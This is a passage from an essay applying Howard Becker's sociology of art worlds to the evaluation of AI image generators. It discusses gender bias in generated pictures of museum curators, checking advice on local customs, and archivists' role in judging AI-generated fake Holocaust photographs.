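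The photograph that raters use for comparison must match the date in the prompt. Someone who asks for Notre-Dame in Paris in 1850 should get a cathedral with no spire, because the medieval spire had come down decades earlier and its replacement went up in 1859. A rater with a recent photograph would mark the accurate picture as wrong. An archivist could find an early photograph or print, and lay raters could then compare the picture with it.

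### Pictured curators

In *When Generative AI Goes to the Museum*, Spennemann and Robinson (2025) had ChatGPT-4o generate 50 pictures of a "typical curator" for each of seven kinds of museum, from art to technology. Only eight of the 350 pictures, or 2.3%, showed a woman. In the countries with figures for curators or similar staff, women's share ranged from 49% in the United Kingdom to 72% in Australia and France. At those rates, roughly 170 to 250 of the pictures would have shown women.

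The article's abstract gives the women's share as 3.5%, and its conclusion mentions 230 pictures. Both numbers seem to come from a first batch made in March 2025, since eight women out of 230 is 3.5%. If so, the 120 pictures the researchers added in September contained no women.

All the pictured curators were white, compared with about 83% of archivists, curators and museum technicians in the United States. Spennemann and Robinson cite an earlier survey of films and books which found that 62% of fictional curators were women, so the pictures didn't simply copy popular culture either.

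Counting men and women in pictures doesn't require museum training. One researcher did all the scoring, which is a weakness for vaguer categories such as "middle-aged" but hardly matters for a result this lopsided. Choosing workforce figures to compare with the pictures takes more care, because the German figures cover only museum directors, the American ones combine curators with archivists and technicians, and the prompt named no country. A labour statistician would probably help more with that choice than a curator.

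The workforce figures also don't determine the right share of women. In a country like Canada, where 70% of curators and conservators are women, a generator that always drew the most common kind of curator would show a woman in almost every picture. One that drew curators at random from the profession would show a woman in about 70% of pictures. A developer has to choose between these aims, but a set of pictures with almost no women meets neither.

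Checking one kind of output doesn't show whether another kind has problems. When Spennemann and Robinson asked ChatGPT-4o to describe a typical curator in words, it mentioned growing ethnic diversity and said that women were strongly represented in social history and fashion museums. A rater who saw only that answer would have missed the problem with the pictures. OpenAI has since replaced the model, so the percentages may not describe its current products.

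Curators do have something to add when they belong to the group being depicted. Nearly all the curators pictured in art and fashion museums carried clipboards, and working curators could say whether they recognise themselves, just as blind people could assess pictures of guide canes.

### Advice on local customs

Unlike the shape of a tower, a custom consists largely of what people expect from one another. In Iran, for example, a taxi driver may politely wave away the fare, and the passenger is supposed to insist on paying. If a visitor follows a chatbot's advice to accept the free ride, the driver loses money and the visitor looks rude. Iranian drivers and passengers are the obvious people to ask whether such advice is right, and the question doesn't involve an art world.

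Becker would probably have agreed. In his dialogue with Pessin, he quotes his teacher Everett Hughes as often saying that sociologists "did not know anything that nobody knew", because they had learned it all from people who took part in the life they studied. Becker adds that this knowledge is spread unevenly, so a researcher has to collect what different people know and put it together.

An evaluator should therefore ask people of different ages, regions and religions. One person isn't enough, since even the Pakistani participants knew quite different things about Nauroz. Disagreement is easier to handle in text than in a picture, because a written answer can explain that families in different regions follow different customs. An ethnographic museum might have a good description of the custom, but it could be fifty years old. That would still be useful to someone writing a historical novel,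 though it could mislead someone about to visit Tehran.

### Photographs of events that never happened

A fake historical photograph can be accurate in every visible detail and still be false, because viewers take it as evidence that somebody was there with a camera. Such pictures of Nazi concentration camps have become common on social media.

In January 2026, German memorials, archives and museums protested against AI-generated Holocaust pictures in an open letter, published in English as Arolsen Archives' *Consistent action against AI generated Holocaust distortions on social media platforms*. They described invented reunions between prisoners and liberators, and invented children crying behind barbed wire. Some accounts post such pictures for advertising revenue, while others want to blur the facts or reverse the roles of victims and perpetrators. The institutions warned that users were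 increasingly doubting real documents. They asked platforms to label all AI-generated content, stop paying accounts that distort history, and work with memorials, archives and other experts on detection. Germany's government made similar demands, according to CTV News' *Alarm in Germany over AI Holocaust imagery*.

Possin (2026) gives the most detailed count so far in *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* ("AI slop writes history"), which the foundation for Hamburg's memorials published in September. Possin collected 50 images and 50 videos posted on Facebook between June and early August. Meta had labelled 52% of the images and 16% of the videos as AI-generated. In about a fifth of the posts, users pointed out the AI in the comments that Facebook displayed as most relevant. The collection was exploratory and centred on one camp, Neuengamme, so the percentages are only a rough guide to Facebook as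 a whole. None of the posts had really gone viral, and half had no more than 115 likes.

Relatives and survivors can expose some fakes without an archivist. *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* (Summers, 2026) describes a post with a supposed photograph of Peter Kraus, a retired doctor in Queensland, at the age of eight. Kraus said that the boy was not him and lacked the glasses he wore at that age. The post also said he was deported to Auschwitz, but he never reached it because his train was diverted after a bridge was bombed. Olga Horak, who survived five camps, died in 2024, and her grandson rejected a portrait of her. These families bear much of the harm, and they knew the faces better than any institution did.

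Families can't check a picture of strangers, though, and fewer survivors are alive each year to check pictures of themselves. This makes archivists more important, because they know the records. In *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026), Abigail Potter of the Library of Congress notes that major international libraries have typically digitised less than 10% of their collections, and archives and museums even less. A rater who searches online for the original of a photograph and finds nothing has therefore learned little, but an archivist can also search the material that hasn't been digitised.

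Even an archivist can rarely prove that no such photograph existed, since the records are incomplete. But archivists routinely ask who took a picture, when, and where the original is, and someone who posts a fake will struggle to answer. These questions will stay useful for longer than the ability to spot fakes by eye. In the same collection, the historian Jana Keck writes that experts may see distortions that children and general audiences miss, but she expects even experts to find them increasingly difficult to see. Someone with no position in an art world could ask the archivist's questions just as well.

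A platform's moderators need to know whether a picture is fake, but AI developers evaluating a generator already know that it made the picture. They need archivists for other tasks, such as suggesting which requests are likely to produce false records and explaining what a large set of pictures gets wrong. Ordinary questions need testing as well as malicious requests, because they too can produce what Mykola Makhortykh and Elizaveta Kuznetsova call "routine Holocaust distortion", a term Makhortykh explains in *Das mnemonische Paradoxon*, published in Politik und Kultur.

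Possin's counts show how such a distortion can appear across a set of images. Prisoners helping or comforting one another appeared in 33% of the posts and grateful freed prisoners in 28%, while only 18% focused on the perpetrators. Dead or badly injured prisoners appeared in 11%. Deep mud appeared in 45 of the 100 posts, but hot days seemed to be absent. A lay rater could have counted all of this, but only someone with historical knowledge could judge how far the overall impression differs from the real camps. The counts also reflect what the account holders chose to post, and Possin suggests that Facebook's rules on violence may explain why so few bodies appeared. To learn what a generator does by default, a researcher would have to give it neutral prompts.

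Archivists couldn't inspect every picture. The Hamburg foundation says that memorial staff have no time in their normal work for a large, structured study of these fakes. It would make more sense for archivists to write the prompts and instructions, and for lay raters to do the counting.

### Becker's method beyond art

At the end of his 1974 paper, Becker extended his method from art to any "event", and called the making of an artwork a special case of this. Under this method, researchers ask exactly who acts together and which conventions coordinate them. They also investigate whether the same people act together regularly, rather than assuming that they do.

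In *Telling About Society*, Becker later extended his analysis of art to descriptions of society, including maps, statistical tables and documentary films. He writes that each of these gives a partial picture that is adequate for some purpose. In place of art worlds, he describes "worlds of makers and users". The world of maps includes cartographers, printers and ship captains, as well as pedestrians looking for a street.

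The method also works for a generated picture in a newspaper or a textbook, but the relevant intermediaries are different. A newspaper's picture editors decide which photographs to print, and they know that readers treat a news photograph as a record. A picture of an invented prisoner might be acceptable on the cover of a novel but not on a front page. Teachers who choose textbooks know how twelve-year-olds are likely to misread a picture, which matters if children miss distortions that experts notice.

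Memorial staff have already acted as intermediaries of this sort. In the collection by Lee and colleagues, Robert Ehrenreich and Michael Haley Goldman recall that a web search for "Did the Holocaust really happen?" in about 2000 tended to return malicious sites. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum expanded its online material and worked with Google to make it more prominent in search results. Its staff were useful because they understood both the history and the questions people were asking.

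This extension keeps the most useful part of Qadri and colleagues' proposal, which is to consider the people who will handle a picture next, as well as its maker and the picture itself. A picture editor can foresee problems that a rater who sees only the picture has no reason to consider.

It also leaves curators with no special role outside the places where they work. A developer who wants to consult picture editors has to show that editors know something relevant, as with curators. Editors may also have contributed to the problem. Spennemann and Robinson speculate that the generated curators were nearly all male because of generic stock photographs in the training data. If they are right, people who choose and supply stock pictures helped create the stereotype, so their approval of a new picture wouldn't be very reassuring.

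The developer still has to decide what a picture is for, because Becker refused to rank ways of representing society and preferred to think of each as "perfect—for something". His account also gives no special weight to the people a mistake would hurt, so the question about harm needs a separate justification.

### Fashion, craft and religious images

Some outputs fall on the border of art, and Becker thought that an activity could gain or lose the status of art. Becker (1975) wrote in *Art Photography in America* that the best way to gain it is to build the full set of institutions that an undisputed art already has. Fashion has built many of them, including museums and critics. A generated picture of a dress could therefore appear in a fashion exhibition, where a curator would know how visitors might receive it. If the same picture appeared in an online shop, customers would need to know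 whether the dress exists and looks like the picture, and they would be harmed if it didn't.

Much the same applies to craft. If a curator objects to the design of a generated carpet and a weaver objects to its knots, the curator's objection matters more for an exhibition label, while the weaver's matters more for a pattern book.

Religious images often have stricter rules. Becker notes that convention fixed much of the content, symbolism and colouring of Italian Renaissance religious painting, which let viewers read a great deal of emotion and meaning into a picture. An art historian can check a generated altarpiece against those conventions. If a congregation will pray in front of the picture, the living tradition matters more, so the developer should ask clergy and worshippers, who are also the people a mistake would offend.

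Even when a picture clearly enters an art world, the facts may still matter. Becker describes a class in which students performed social science as theatre. The social science students insisted that the material be true, while the theatre students thought its truth didn't matter if the performance worked. Becker agreed with the theatre students that it might not matter. But when a student called Tom told a story about his own family, the class was moved only if the story was true, and the thought that it might not be made them angry. Becker concluded that for works like that there is "no art without truth". A gallery that showed a generated portrait as a photograph of a real survivor would have the same problem, and a curator's opinion of the composition wouldn't solve it.

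### When nobody knows where a picture will end up

The three questions assume that the evaluator knows how people will use the output, but often nobody does. Becker observes that road maps serve drivers well but sometimes mislead pedestrians, and that the makers of a representation can't fully control how people later use it. A student might generate a grainy portrait of a frightened boy for a school play's poster, and a stranger might copy it and post it as a photograph of a real child in Auschwitz.

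A developer can't test every possible use, but it can test what users most commonly ask for first. It can then add rarer uses that would do serious harm, and consult people who know about them. Under this approach, a grainy portrait from the 1940s deserves an archivist's attention even if most users only want a poster, while a picture of the Lotus Tower probably doesn't.

A label attached to the picture would also help, but labels get lost. Possin found an AI company's watermark on about a quarter of the videos and on one of the 50 images. A teacher can still ask where an unlabelled photograph came from, and leave it out of the lesson if nobody knows.
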